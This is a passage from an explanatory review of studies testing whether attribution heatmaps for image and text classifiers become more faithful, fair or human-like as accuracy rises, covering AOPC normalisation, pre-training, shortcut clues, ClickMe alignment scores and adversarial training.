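A classifier could therefore ignore the circles, count squares as evidence against a high score, and still be right every time. A faithful heatmap of that classifier would look wrong next to the ground truth. Binder and colleagues think their classifier learned to treat a large share of squares as evidence for "low". The total number of shapes varied a little, with a standard deviation of 2, so the training data contained some information about which formula was right. Pictures with 5 to 50 shapes would have contained much more. As with the two neighbouring pixels, adding more pictures of the same kind is a slow way to solve the problem.

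All 1,500 pictures were made the same way, so the experiment mainly varied their number. We can't tell from it whether the maps improved because of the extra pictures or the higher accuracy, since map quality and accuracy rose together and then levelled off together.

The experiment also offers little reassurance about the tumour classifiers, because its weakest classifier had a balanced accuracy of 0.75, whereas the tumour classifiers reached 0.65 for tumour grade and 0.64 for hormone receptor status. Binder and colleagues warn against using the experiment to work out how many medical images are enough, because the synthetic images are so simple.

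### Familiar labels, unfamiliar photographs

Variety matters more in Samek and colleagues' comparison of MIT Places and SUN397, where gradient maps did worse than a random ranking on SUN397, the collection unfamiliar to the network. They used the same trained network for both collections, so neither the number of training pictures nor the quality of training can explain a difference between the two. Missing classes can't explain it either, because they made sure that the SUN397 categories were also MIT Places labels.

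They blame derivatives that training had not shaped properly, and suggest that LRP and deconvolution suffered less because these methods explain the score as a whole rather than its response to small changes. The explanation is reasonable, since training rewards a network for correct outputs on the training pictures and doesn't directly constrain how the output changes around other pictures. But they did not test it, and it doesn't fully fit the result. If the derivatives were meaningless, the gradient's ranking should be about as good as a random one, but it was worse. For that to happen, the gradient has to rank highly regions that matter less than average, or cluster the damage so that it lowers the score less than scattered damage would.

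Lower confidence on unfamiliar pictures doesn't fully explain the result either, because it would shrink the AOPC of every ranking, including the random one, but wouldn't by itself put the gradient below random. The gradient maps weren't noticeably noisier on SUN397, at least by file size, which averaged 183 kilobytes for both collections.

Training a second network on SUN397 would help to identify the cause. If the cause is distance from the training data, the second network's gradient maps should be better on SUN397 and worse on MIT Places. If they are still worse on SUN397, the cause is probably something about the photographs.

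### Pre-training on photographs or on brain scans

Hospitals rarely have enough labelled scans to train a large network from scratch, so they often fine-tune a pre-trained one, adjusting some or all of its weights on their own data. Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, tested whether the images used for pre-training affect the fine-tuned network's heatmaps.

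They took slices of brain scans from about 1,000 healthy adults and added three to five artificial lesions to each. All the lesions in a slice were either round or irregular, and the network had to say which. They defined the two types by compactness, which compares a lesion's area $A$ with that of a circle with the same perimeter $p$:

$$\text{compactness} = \frac{4\pi A}{p^2}$$

Round lesions had to have a compactness above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4, where a circle has a compactness of 1. The researchers had placed the lesions themselves, so they knew the ground-truth heatmap for every slice.

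All the networks used the VGG-16 design. Some started from weights trained on ImageNet, and the others from weights trained to tell male from female brains in 24,924 slices without lesions. Oliveira and colleagues then fine-tuned them on the lesion task to five degrees, from one block of convolutional layers to the whole network. For each degree, they trained 15 networks with different random seeds and kept the most accurate.

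The researchers scored each heatmap by taking as many of its highest-ranked pixels as there were lesion pixels and calculating what share of them lay inside a lesion. If the lesions cover 500 pixels and 350 of the 500 highest-ranked pixels fall inside them, the score is 0.7. They used 2,371 test slices that all the networks had classified correctly, so misclassifications could not lower the scores.

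All but the least fine-tuned networks were more than 90% accurate. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet were more accurate than those pre-trained on brain scans, but their heatmaps were worse with every attribution method when Oliveira and colleagues fine-tuned only one or two blocks. The maps generally improved with more fine-tuning, though for some methods they levelled off or got slightly worse at the fourth of the five steps. Deconvolution gave particularly poor maps after ImageNet pre-training, often showing a regular grid in the shape of the brain.

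Across the networks, higher accuracy went with better heatmaps. Oliveira and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with networks of similar accuracy, and those pre-trained on brain scans had better heatmaps for every attribution method. This is the best evidence here that training data can affect heatmaps other than by raising accuracy. It also suggests that a larger and more varied data set is not always better. ImageNet contains over a million photographs of a thousand kinds of object, while the brain scans came from only about 600 people, with roughly 41 slices each. The brain scans seem to have helped because they resembled the images that the heatmaps were later used to explain.

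One weakness of the matching is that it will tend to select the less successful ImageNet runs or the more successful runs of the other group, since ImageNet networks were more accurate overall. The brain scans used for pre-training and fine-tuning also came from the same project and were processed the same way, so a hospital that pre-trains on scans from elsewhere may see less benefit.

It is also unclear why the maps were better. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that ImageNet networks keep features for objects such as cats and dogs, and that these features disturb methods that pass activations back through the network. But the score compares a map with the lesions, not with what the network used. Brain tissue outside the lesions can act as a suppressor by helping a network subtract the background from the lesion area. If a network relied on this tissue, its map would score lower even if the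 attribution method were perfectly faithful. The worse maps could therefore be accurately showing that their networks used more of the background. A perturbation test on each network would help to distinguish the two explanations.

Heatmap quality varied widely within every group. Even highly accurate networks produced some very good heatmaps and some very poor ones, so better pre-training raises average quality but does not make a particular patient's heatmap trustworthy.

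The benefit of pre-training may also depend on how much data is available for the final task. In *Interpreting models interpreting brain dynamics*, pre-training clearly improved accuracy in detecting Alzheimer's disease when there were few training examples, but the advantage almost disappeared as the training set grew. Any gap in heatmap quality might not shrink at the same rate, since Oliveira and colleagues found differences between the heatmaps of equally accurate networks.

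### Are explanations worse for under-represented groups?

A data set can be large and varied overall but contain few examples of some groups of people. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) examined whether explanations are less faithful for some groups than for others. They used tables of data, not images, and methods that explain a classifier by fitting a simpler model to its outputs. They measured quality by fidelity, which is how often the simpler model gives the same answer as the classifier. Fidelity is a form of faithfulness because it compares the simpler model's answers with the classifier's, not with the correct ones.

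The study used four data sets, on income, the American bar exam, deaths in intensive care and reoffending, and calculated for each how far fidelity in the worst-served group fell below the average. When LIME explained a neural network, the shortfall was 21.4 percentage points for the bar exam and 6.9 points for income, but less than 1 point for the other two. The bar exam data had five racial groups while the others had two groups each, and the worst of five groups tends to be further from the average than the worst of two.

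The group with the least faithful explanations is not necessarily the smallest. For income, fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women, and the sex with lower fidelity was 6.9 points below the average. If that sex makes up a share $q$ of the people, its 6.9-point shortfall equals $(1-q) \times 20.6$, so $q \approx 0.67$ and the explanations were worse for the larger group. Balagopalan and colleagues report that the groups with the worst explanations were generally, but not always, minorities.

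They also balanced the training data by repeating examples from the smaller groups until all groups were the same size. The table shows the worst-served group's shortfall, in percentage points, when the classifier was a neural network. The additive model, one of the simple models they fitted, adds up a separate curve for each feature.

| Data and explanation | Original training data | Balanced training data |
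|---|---|---|
| Income, LIME | 6.9 | 6.4 |
| Bar exam, LIME | 21.4 | 12.6 |
| Bar exam, additive model | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Bar exam, decision tree | 11.5 | 17.4 |

Balancing helped in one case, made little difference in two and hurt in the fourth. This is not very surprising, because repeating an example gives it more weight but adds no new information about the group. Adding new people from the smaller groups might have helped more, but the experiment didn't include any.

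Another experiment suggests that gaps in fidelity depend on how the groups differ, as well as on their sizes. When Balagopalan and colleagues kept only ten features of the intensive care data, chosen to reveal almost nothing about a patient's sex, the gaps fell to between 0 and 0.6 points. However, the classifiers predicted death for only about 3% of patients, and a simple model can easily match a classifier that nearly always gives the same answer. Decision trees still had gaps of up to 6.6 points on a measure based on ranking patients by risk.

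SHAP had no fidelity gap between groups when it used the same features as the classifier. Its scores always add up to the classifier's output, much as LRP's relevance is meant to, so its fidelity is perfect for every group by construction. But a correct total doesn't show that SHAP divided it correctly among the features, and the individual scores could still be less reliable for some groups.

One could easily run a similar check on images by calculating AOPC separately for each group. Each group would need its own random baseline, because the classifier may be less confident about some groups. Equal results would not settle whether the explanations are fair. In their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that equal attributions across groups are necessary for fairness but not sufficient, because some groups may still be less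 able to understand the explanations or act on them.

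## Do heatmaps improve as a network is trained to higher accuracy?

Samek and colleagues' evidence for a link between heatmaps and accuracy is one graph with a short discussion. The graph shows that the performance of a network trained on CIFAR-10 and the AOPC of its heatmaps both rose during training.

Their explanation is that a well-trained network responds to the relevant structures in a picture, while a poorly trained one relies on global image statistics. For example, an early version of the network might classify a picture as a ship because most of it is blue. Every blue region would then contribute a little, so no ranking of the regions would be much better than another, and destroying the top few would hardly change the score. Once the network has learned to recognise hulls and masts, a few regions matter a lot, and a faithful heatmap can rank them first.

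Samek and colleagues also suggested that AOPC might help people judge a network on unlabelled pictures, because it needs no labels. They limited this suggestion to comparisons between networks with the same structure. They did not aim to study the relation between performance and heatmap quality in depth, and left that to future research.

### A more confident network gets a higher AOPC

Because AOPC depends partly on the classifier's confidence, it can rise without any improvement in the heatmaps. If we halve every score in the earlier example with three regions, the AOPC halves too, although the heatmap ranks the regions in the same order and the score falls by the same proportion at each step:

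| Regions destroyed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | AOPC | AOPC divided by starting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Halved scores | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

This matters a lot for the CIFAR-10 experiment because networks usually become more confident during training. An untrained network with ten classes typically gives each class a probability of about 0.1. If AOPC uses these probabilities, it cannot exceed about 0.1 at the start of training, however good the heatmap is. For a trained network that gives the original image's class a probability of 0.9, the limit is about 0.9. AOPC could therefore rise severalfold during training even if the heatmaps ranked the regions at random throughout.

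Subtracting the AOPC of a random ranking doesn't solve the problem. In the example, the difference between the heatmap's AOPC and the random ranking's still falls from 0.31 to 0.16 when the scores are halved. Dividing by the starting score would work here, but the AOPC formula of Samek and colleagues averages the raw drops in score, and they describe no correction for confidence in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Their curves may partly reflect the network's increased confidence.

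This also weakens the case for using AOPC to judge networks without labels. A network's average confidence doesn't require labels either, and takes only one run per picture. In their main experiments, Samek and colleagues destroyed 100 regions of each picture and repeated the process ten times, which takes about 1,000 runs per picture. To justify the extra runs, AOPC would have to predict accuracy better than average confidence does, and they did not compare the two.

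Even dividing by the starting score is not enough in general. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with four small models that all output 1 when their four inputs are 1. To find the lowest and highest possible AOPC, they ranked the inputs of the first two models, which are linear, by their true contributions. For the other two they searched all 24 orders in which one can set the inputs to zero. (They leave out the zero fall at the start, so they divide by 4 instead of 5.)

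| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| $0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| $0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| $0.7(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ or } x_4)$ | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| $0.7(x_1 \text{ and } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ and } x_4)$ | 0.65 | 0.925 |

For the first model, removing inputs in the best order produces falls of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. The second model relies mostly on one input, so its score falls sooner and a perfect heatmap gets 0.90. The third has a spare for each input, so removing $x_1$ has no effect while $x_2$ remains, and a perfect heatmap gets only 0.60, even though the second and third models start with the same score.

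For this reason, training could raise or lower AOPC. A network that learns to recognise a car from either its wheels or its windscreen alone becomes more like the third model. It may label more cars correctly, but the highest AOPC any heatmap can reach will fall.

Edin and colleagues propose to place each AOPC within the range that is possible for that model and input:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{highest}} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}$$

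After normalisation, an AOPC of 0.725 becomes 0.90 for the first model and 0.68 for the second. The test covered twelve text classifiers. On short restaurant and business reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another. Normalising changed the ranking of the classifiers much more than the ranking of attribution methods within a classifier. On a set of news articles, the rank correlation between the orders before and after normalising was 0.25 for classifiers and 0.90 for methods.

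They recommend normalising even when two networks differ only in the random seed used for training, though their twelve classifiers differed in structure or training data. The same argument applies to one network at two stages of training, because its weights change in between. Normalising takes a lot of computation, since finding the limits exactly means trying every order of the regions. Their approximate search keeps only the best few orders at each step, but with five orders and 100 regions it still takes about 50,000 runs per picture.

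### Ninety stages of training

In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) studied heatmaps during training on a much larger scale than the CIFAR-10 experiment. They trained three convolutional networks from scratch on sets of 80 ImageNet classes, each with 104,000 training pictures and 4,000 test pictures. The networks were VGG16, a plain stack of layers; ResNet50, which adds skip connections; and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern design that borrows ideas from transformers. For three of the sets, they used each network at ten stages of training, which gave 90 classifiers with accuracies between 10% and 80%.

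They explained the classifiers with Grad-CAM and with CRAFT, a concept-based method. CRAFT breaks down the activations of a network's last convolutional layer into recurring patterns, estimates how much each pattern contributes to the class score, and shows where the patterns occur in a picture. For both methods they measured the faithfulness correlation, which compares features' importance with the fall in the score when those features are removed. For CRAFT they also calculated the area over the deletion curve, as in AOPC, and a similar area for ROAR, the test that retrains the network after each deletion.

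The other measures described how the explanations looked and how stable they were. Sparseness is high when most of the importance is in a few places on the map. Sensitivity is how much the explanation changes when the picture changes slightly, and researchers usually want it to be low.

| Measure, as accuracy rose | Grad-CAM | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | No consistent trend | No consistent trend |
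| Deletion and ROAR areas | Not reported | Rose for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, stayed low for VGG16 |
| Sensitivity | Rose strongly for VGG16 and ResNet50, slightly and late for ConvNeXt-Tiny | Very low overall, rose mainly for ConvNeXt-Tiny |
| Simplicity | Maps became much sparser for VGG16, somewhat sparser for ResNet50 | Hardly changed |

The first row is the most relevant to the 2015 claim. Halving every fall in the score leaves a correlation unchanged, so higher confidence alone can't raise it the way it raises AOPC. By this measure, Grad-CAM maps did not become more faithful in any of the three networks as accuracy rose, though the measure may have been too noisy to detect a modest improvement.

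CRAFT's deletion area did rise for two of the networks, but the same objection applies as for the CIFAR-10 curves. The ROAR area may have a similar problem. If it measures falls from the classifier's own accuracy, a classifier that starts at 10% can lose at most 10 points, far fewer than one that starts at 80%. Confidence and accuracy don't fully explain these results, though, because VGG16 also became more accurate during training and its areas stayed low. Göller and colleagues attribute this to limits of VGG16's design, and redundancy like that in the third toy model could be another reason.

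Göller and colleagues describe their findings more favourably in the abstract and introduction than their results support. In the abstract, they write that sensitivity fell as ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny were trained, but in the results it rose for both networks with Grad-CAM and for ConvNeXt-Tiny with CRAFT. In the introduction, they write that both networks improved in "correctness", meaning that their explanations changed more when the weights were randomised. The results show the opposite for CRAFT, and the Grad-CAM scores were so close to zero that Göller and colleagues consider the measure unsuitable for that method. They also write in the introduction that explanations became less simple in the two complex networks, although ResNet50's Grad-CAM maps became sparser.

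Some of the confusion may come from mixing up changes during training and differences between networks. For example, ConvNeXt-Tiny had the least sensitive Grad-CAM maps of the three networks, but they did not become less sensitive as its accuracy rose.

The increase in sensitivity could be a side effect of the maps becoming sparser. If all the importance in a row of 14 cells lies in one cell, and a small change to the picture moves it to the next cell, the old and new maps don't overlap. If the importance is spread evenly over seven cells and moves by one cell, six of the seven still overlap. Low sensitivity doesn't prove that a map is good either, since a map that never changes has a sensitivity of zero.

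### Sharper maps in networks that do not generalise

Göller and colleagues found that maps became sparser as accuracy rose, which could be why trained networks seem to have more intuitive heatmaps. But maps can also become sharper when a network fails on new data. In *Identifying Trends in Feature Attributions During Training of Neural Networks*, Terzieva, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) computed LRP and Grad-CAM maps throughout training and summarised the scores by the sum of their absolute values and by their entropy, which is high when importance is spread evenly and low when it is concentrated. The usual formula gives an entropy of 2 bits for four equally important regions and about 1.4 bits for regions with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%.

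The sum rose and the entropy fell during training, whether or not the networks generalised. The rising sum is not surprising, at least for LRP, because LRP scores add up approximately to the class score. If training raises the class score, the sum should rise too. The falling entropy matters more here, because someone watching a badly overfitted network's maps become cleaner during training could conclude that the network was learning to recognise the objects, even though its accuracy on new pictures had stopped improving.

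In their summary of this study, Göller and colleagues add that the attributions were very unstable early in training and stabilized only after accuracy had levelled off. If so, we can't judge from accuracy alone when the maps are ready to use.

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for text classifiers. He took two small language models already trained on general text and fine-tuned them for five epochs (passes through the training data). One task was to judge whether a film review was positive, and the other was to decide whether a sentence answered a question. After each epoch, he calculated gradient times input for every token (a word or part of a word) in 500 validation examples. He defined drift as 1 minus the rank correlation between the new attributions and those from the previous epoch.

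Drift dropped early, and according to Dhayalkar the attributions stabilised at epoch 3 in every run. Accuracy at that point was within 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points of its peak. But his definition of stability makes epoch 3 almost inevitable. With $D_t$ as the drift between epochs $t-1$ and $t$, he looks for the first $t$ at which

$$\frac{D_t + D_{t+1}}{2} \le \mathrm{median}(D_2, D_3, D_4, D_5)$$

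If drift falls at every epoch, the median of the four values is the average of the middle two, $D_3$ and $D_4$, so the condition holds at $t = 3$ but not at $t = 2$. Drifts of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give epoch 3, and so do drifts of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, although the attributions in the second series are still changing drastically at the end. The runs did show falling drift, but their stabilising at the same epoch adds little to that observation.

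Stable attributions are not necessarily good ones. Drift measures how much a network's attributions have changed since an earlier point in training, so it would also fall if the network consistently relied on the wrong evidence.

### When accuracy reveals what the network uses

Researchers can avoid uncertainty about what a network relies on by giving it only one useful clue. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) did this in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, using photographs of pairs of similar bird species. They randomly assigned new labels, so the birds no longer predicted the labels. Then they altered part of every picture with a positive label, using a watermark, blurring, noise, or a change of brightness or hue. A network that ignored the alteration could exceed 50% accuracy on new pictures only by luck, and with 200 test pictures it would reach 60% about three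 times in 1,000.

Accuracy in this experiment shows how successfully the network uses the clue, which makes it a much better test of the maps than accuracy on ordinary photographs. If $F$ is the altered area and $s_i$ the score of pixel $i$, the share of attribution on the clue is

$$\mathrm{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks and expected this share to rise as each network became more accurate. They tested the gradient, an average of gradients over noisy copies of the picture, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. Only SHAP on pictures with watermarks showed a reasonably consistent rise. For the other combinations, the trend was very mild or noisy.

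The rise for SHAP is encouraging because the pictures alone can't explain it. In Clark and colleagues' cat and dog experiment, watermarks received importance even in networks that had not learned to use them. Here the test pictures and their watermarks stayed the same throughout training, so only the network's weights could change the share.

The lack of a trend elsewhere is harder to interpret, because the share of attribution on the clue doesn't have to rise steadily with accuracy. A network with 60% accuracy might already use only the clue but detect it badly, in which case a faithful map would put all the attribution on the clue.

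By the end of training, though, the altered area should receive close to 100% of the attribution. About 70% of the networks reached more than 95% accuracy, but no method consistently gave the area nearly all the attribution. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% when the area covered 40% of the picture, compared with the 40% expected from a map with no information. So even when a network relies almost entirely on a known part of the picture, the heatmap may place much of the importance elsewhere, and training the network to higher accuracy doesn't remove that error.

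The methods also tended to find a watermark more easily than the absence of one. A network can use both as evidence, since a picture without a watermark belongs to the negative class. Zhou and colleagues therefore warn that heatmaps can mislead people about why a network gave a negative answer.

Dhayalkar also planted a clue, but left the original labels unchanged. He put an artificial token that matched the label in front of 80% of the training examples and none of the validation examples. The token's share of the attribution peaked around epoch 3, while validation accuracy remained fairly high. The best accuracy was between 1.3 and 4.4 points lower with the planted token than without it. An accuracy of, say, 89.9% on film reviews would alone give no reason to suspect a shortcut, but the attributions for training examples showed one.

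In that case, accuracy and attributions gave different information about the same network. Dhayalkar did not delete the token to measure how much the predictions depended on it. The later decline in its share could therefore mean either that the networks came to rely on it less or that gradient times input became a worse measure of their reliance.

### Are the maps better when the network is right or sure?

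A network's overall accuracy hides large differences between pictures. We might expect better heatmaps for objects the network recognises easily than for those it guesses at. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, examined this using computer-generated scenes of three to ten coloured shapes. The network had to answer questions such as what material the small cyan sphere was made of. Each of the 39,761 simple questions concerned one object, whose outline served as the ground truth. The background was uniform and contained no clue to the answer.

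They calculated how much of each map's total relevance fell on the right object. The network answered 98.2% of these questions correctly, and they used only the correct answers. The table compares all of those with the ones to which the network gave a probability above 0.99999, and with questions about large objects:

| Method | All correct answers | Very confident | Large object |
|---|---|---|---|
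| LRP | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.29 |

Maps were slightly better for very confident answers, and LRP maps also varied less. Arras and colleagues suggest that a less confident network may not distinguish clearly between several objects, so relevance spreads over all of them. If so, the more diffuse maps are faithful and the flaw is in the network, as expected from the 2015 claim.

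Object size could also explain part of the difference. A uniform map would score higher on a larger object because more of the relevance would fall on it. Large objects are probably easier to recognise too, so the confident group may contain more of them. Arras and colleagues did not compare confident and less confident answers for objects of the same size. The choice of method mattered far more than confidence did, since no method gained more than 0.06 from higher confidence.

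Arras and colleagues left out wrong answers because these answers would have added noise to the evaluation. This makes sense for comparing methods, but it doesn't show whether maps are worse when the network is wrong. Also, if the network describes the wrong sphere, a faithful map should mark that sphere, but comparing the map with the outline of the right one would count this as an error.

The hospital study by Chapagai and colleagues did include cases the models got wrong. For the 520 findings in the Stanford set that radiologists had also located, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline 58% of the time for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and 38% for a vision transformer, compared with 89% for the radiologists.

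The convolutional network's maps were more accurate for findings it had detected, while the transformer's were less accurate. Over all 827 outlined findings from Stanford, the convolutional network's maps hit the right place in 54% of cases, and in 69% of the cases it had detected. The transformer's maps did so in 37% of cases overall, but in only 15% of those it had detected. The mix of diseases may account for some of this, because some are much easier to locate than others. On X-rays from the hospital that supplied the networks' training data, the convolutional network's maps located an enlarged heart 96% of the time, but in the Vietnamese data they located thickening of the lining of the lungs only 5% of the time.

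Chapagai and colleagues then asked whether maps could separate correct alarms from false ones. They measured each map's concentration by dividing the share of importance inside the chest region by the share of the picture that region covers. If 60% of the importance lies in a region that covers 40% of the picture, the concentration is 1.5. For the convolutional network, typical values were between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and false alarms.

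At the training hospital, a random correct alarm from this network had a more concentrated map than a random false alarm 48% of the time, which is no better than chance. The correct alarm had higher confidence, measured as the distance between the network's score and the alarm threshold, in 65% of such pairs. In the Vietnamese data, the figures were 62% for concentration and 69% for confidence. The 62% was due in large part to differences between diseases. When Chapagai and colleagues looked at one disease at one site at a time, concentration distinguished correct from false alarms better than chance in only 3 of 20 cases for the convolutional network and in none of 23 for the transformer.

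This is a rather coarse test of a heatmap. A network that wrongly predicts pneumonia is probably still relying on the lung area of the image, so its heatmaps should concentrate on the chest whether the prediction is right or wrong. A measure based on the exact location of each disease might do better, but it would require outlines of the diseased areas, which are not available when the network is in use.

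When the convolutional network did not report a disease, its maps were usually more concentrated if it had missed the disease than if the patient didn't have it. Chapagai and colleagues interpret the misses as cases where the network had found evidence, but not enough to report the disease. A doctor who took a concentrated map as a sign that the network was right would therefore be more likely to trust it when it had missed something.

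Confidence was also more useful than map concentration for deciding which alarms to keep. In the Vietnamese data, 57% of the convolutional network's alarms were false. Keeping the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42%, and keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50%. At the training hospital, selecting alarms by map concentration increased the share of false ones from 63.6% to 64.8%.

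## Do more accurate networks look where people look?

The 2015 paper's third statement, that heatmaps become more intuitive as accuracy rises, is hard to test because people differ in what they find intuitive. Researchers at Brown University made intuitiveness measurable by asking people to mark the parts of a photograph that help identify the object in it. They could then compare these marks with the heatmaps of many networks, a broader test than following one network through training.

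### Two clicking games

Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues (2017), in *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?*, collected the first maps with Clicktionary, an online game for two. One player, the teacher, sees a photograph, and the other, the student, sees a blank square. The teacher drags the mouse over the photograph to uncover small patches for the student, who types the name of the object as soon as possible. Pairs score better with fewer patches, so teachers have a reason to start with the most informative part. Each new patch appears next to the last one, so teachers can't scatter patches across the picture. A pixel's importance is the average number of times teachers uncovered it. In a picture of glasses, the frame was more important than the lenses.

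Players agreed closely. When the researchers split them at random into two groups and averaged the maps within each group, the two averages had a rank correlation of 0.79 to 0.88, depending on the set of pictures. The game measures what people consider useful for recognition, and its maps had a correlation of only 0.14 with maps of where people look when they view a picture without a task.

Clicktionary covered only a few hundred pictures, because every player needs a partner. *Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) replaced the guessing partner with a neural network in a new game called ClickMe. The player sees the object's name above the picture and paints over the parts that matter most for recognising it. The round ends when the right answer is among the network's top five guesses, or after seven seconds. 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps for 196,499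 ImageNet photographs. They nearly always marked the faces of animals, even of snakes, and often the wheels, engines or cockpits of vehicles.

There is little sign that players learned to click on whatever helps a network. The 200 most frequent players got a correct answer from the network in 53.64% of their first rounds and 53.61% of their later ones. The maps from the two games had a correlation of 0.59 for the ten pictures that appeared in both.

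The clicks also mark parts that people need to recognize what a picture shows. In a separate experiment, volunteers had about half a second to decide whether a picture showed an animal. They reached their best performance with only 6% of the pixels visible when those were pixels that ClickMe players had marked. When the visible pixels came from maps of free viewing, volunteers needed the whole picture to do as well.

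### From clicks to a score

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, turned these maps into a score for human alignment. For each of $N$ photographs, they calculated the rank correlation $\rho$ between the network's gradient map $h_n$ and the average human map $\phi_n$. Then they averaged over the photographs and divided by the agreement between people:

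$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{0.66}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho(h_n, \phi_n)$$

The 0.66 is the average correlation between the maps of two random halves of the players, over 1,000 splits. A network scores 100% if it agrees with people as well as the two halves agree with each other. A score of 38% corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.25.

A map can score well above zero without containing any information about the picture, because objects tend to be near the centre of a photograph. In the ClickMe study, two players' maps correlated at 0.58 when they were for the same picture and at 0.18 when they were for different pictures. If 0.58 counts as 100%, a player's map for a different picture would score 31%.

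### Alignment rises, then falls

Fel and colleagues scored 84 networks, from old convolutional designs to vision transformers, on their alignment with people. DenseNet121 had the highest alignment, at 38%. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, alignment fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt was the most accurate, labelling 85.8% of the test photographs correctly, but its alignment was only 22%. BagNet33, which classifies a photograph by its small patches, had the same alignment with an accuracy of 63%. Only 42 of the 84 networks matched people better than the average of all the human maps did. That average favours the centre and is the same for every photograph.

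*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports the same pattern in a larger and newer collection of networks. Alignment rose with accuracy up to a Wide ResNet-50 trained with adversarial training, a way of making networks harder to fool. This network accounted for about 50% of the variance in the human maps. Alignment dropped steeply among more accurate networks.

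Some of their networks had large-scale pre-training, for example on captioned images from the web (CLIP) or on unlabelled images (DINO). Training data and method were related to alignment among the less accurate networks but not among the more accurate ones, so there is no sign that more pre-training brings a network's heatmaps back towards people's clicks. However, all the networks had a final round of training on ImageNet, so the result may not apply to models used without this step.

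A rise followed by a fall would explain why the 2015 impression seemed right at the time. The network at the peak dates from 2018, so the networks that Samek and colleagues knew were probably all on the rising side. At that stage, a network gained accuracy mainly by learning to recognise objects, for example by using hulls and masts instead of blue water. Once it can do that, its remaining errors are in photographs where the object alone isn't enough to identify the class. Textures, backgrounds or even written labels can help there, but few people would click on them.

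### Why adversarial training clears up the gradient

Adversarial training changes each training picture slightly, in whatever way misleads the network most, and then trains the network on the changed picture. If $\delta$ is the change, $\epsilon$ the largest change allowed for any pixel, $\theta$ the network's weights and $L$ its error on an example, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

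Networks trained like this are often less accurate on ordinary pictures, but their gradient maps look much clearer to people. Tsipras and colleagues first noticed this, according to Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*

A small example shows how both effects can have the same cause. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. One pixel on the object has the value $y$ plus noise, and each of 100 background pixels has the value $0.1y$ plus noise. The noise is independent, with a standard deviation of 1. The best linear classifier weights each pixel by the strength of its signal, so the object pixel gets a weight of 1 and each background pixel 0.1. Suppose an attacker can shift every pixel by 0.1. This can cancel the signal in the background pixels, leaving only noise, so the best classifier under attack ignores them.

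| Training | Accuracy, ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack | Object pixel's share of the gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92% | 74% | 9% |
| Adversarial | 84% | 82% | 100% |

Adversarial training lowers accuracy by 8 points here and makes the map perfectly clear. The attacker must not be too strong, because a shift of 1 would also cancel the object pixel's signal and leave the network with nothing to learn. Read from bottom to top, the table also suggests why alignment might fall as networks improve. A network that learns to add up many weak clues from the background becomes more accurate, but its map moves away from the object, even though the gradient describes the classifier exactly.

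Srinivas and colleagues explain the effect for deep networks with geometry. Most arrangements of pixels look like static, and those that look like photographs form a thin, curved sheet among them, called a manifold. A small change to a photograph can move it along the sheet, to another plausible photograph, or off the sheet. Split the gradient $g$ into a part along the sheet and a part $g_{\text{off}}$ at right angles to it. For weak random noise $u$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the output changes by about $g \cdot u$. If $u_{\text{off}}$ is the part of the noise that leads off the sheet, then

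$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]} \approx \frac{\sigma^2\lVert g_{\text{off}}\rVert^2}{\sigma^2\lVert g\rVert^2} = \frac{\lVert g_{\text{off}}\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2}$$

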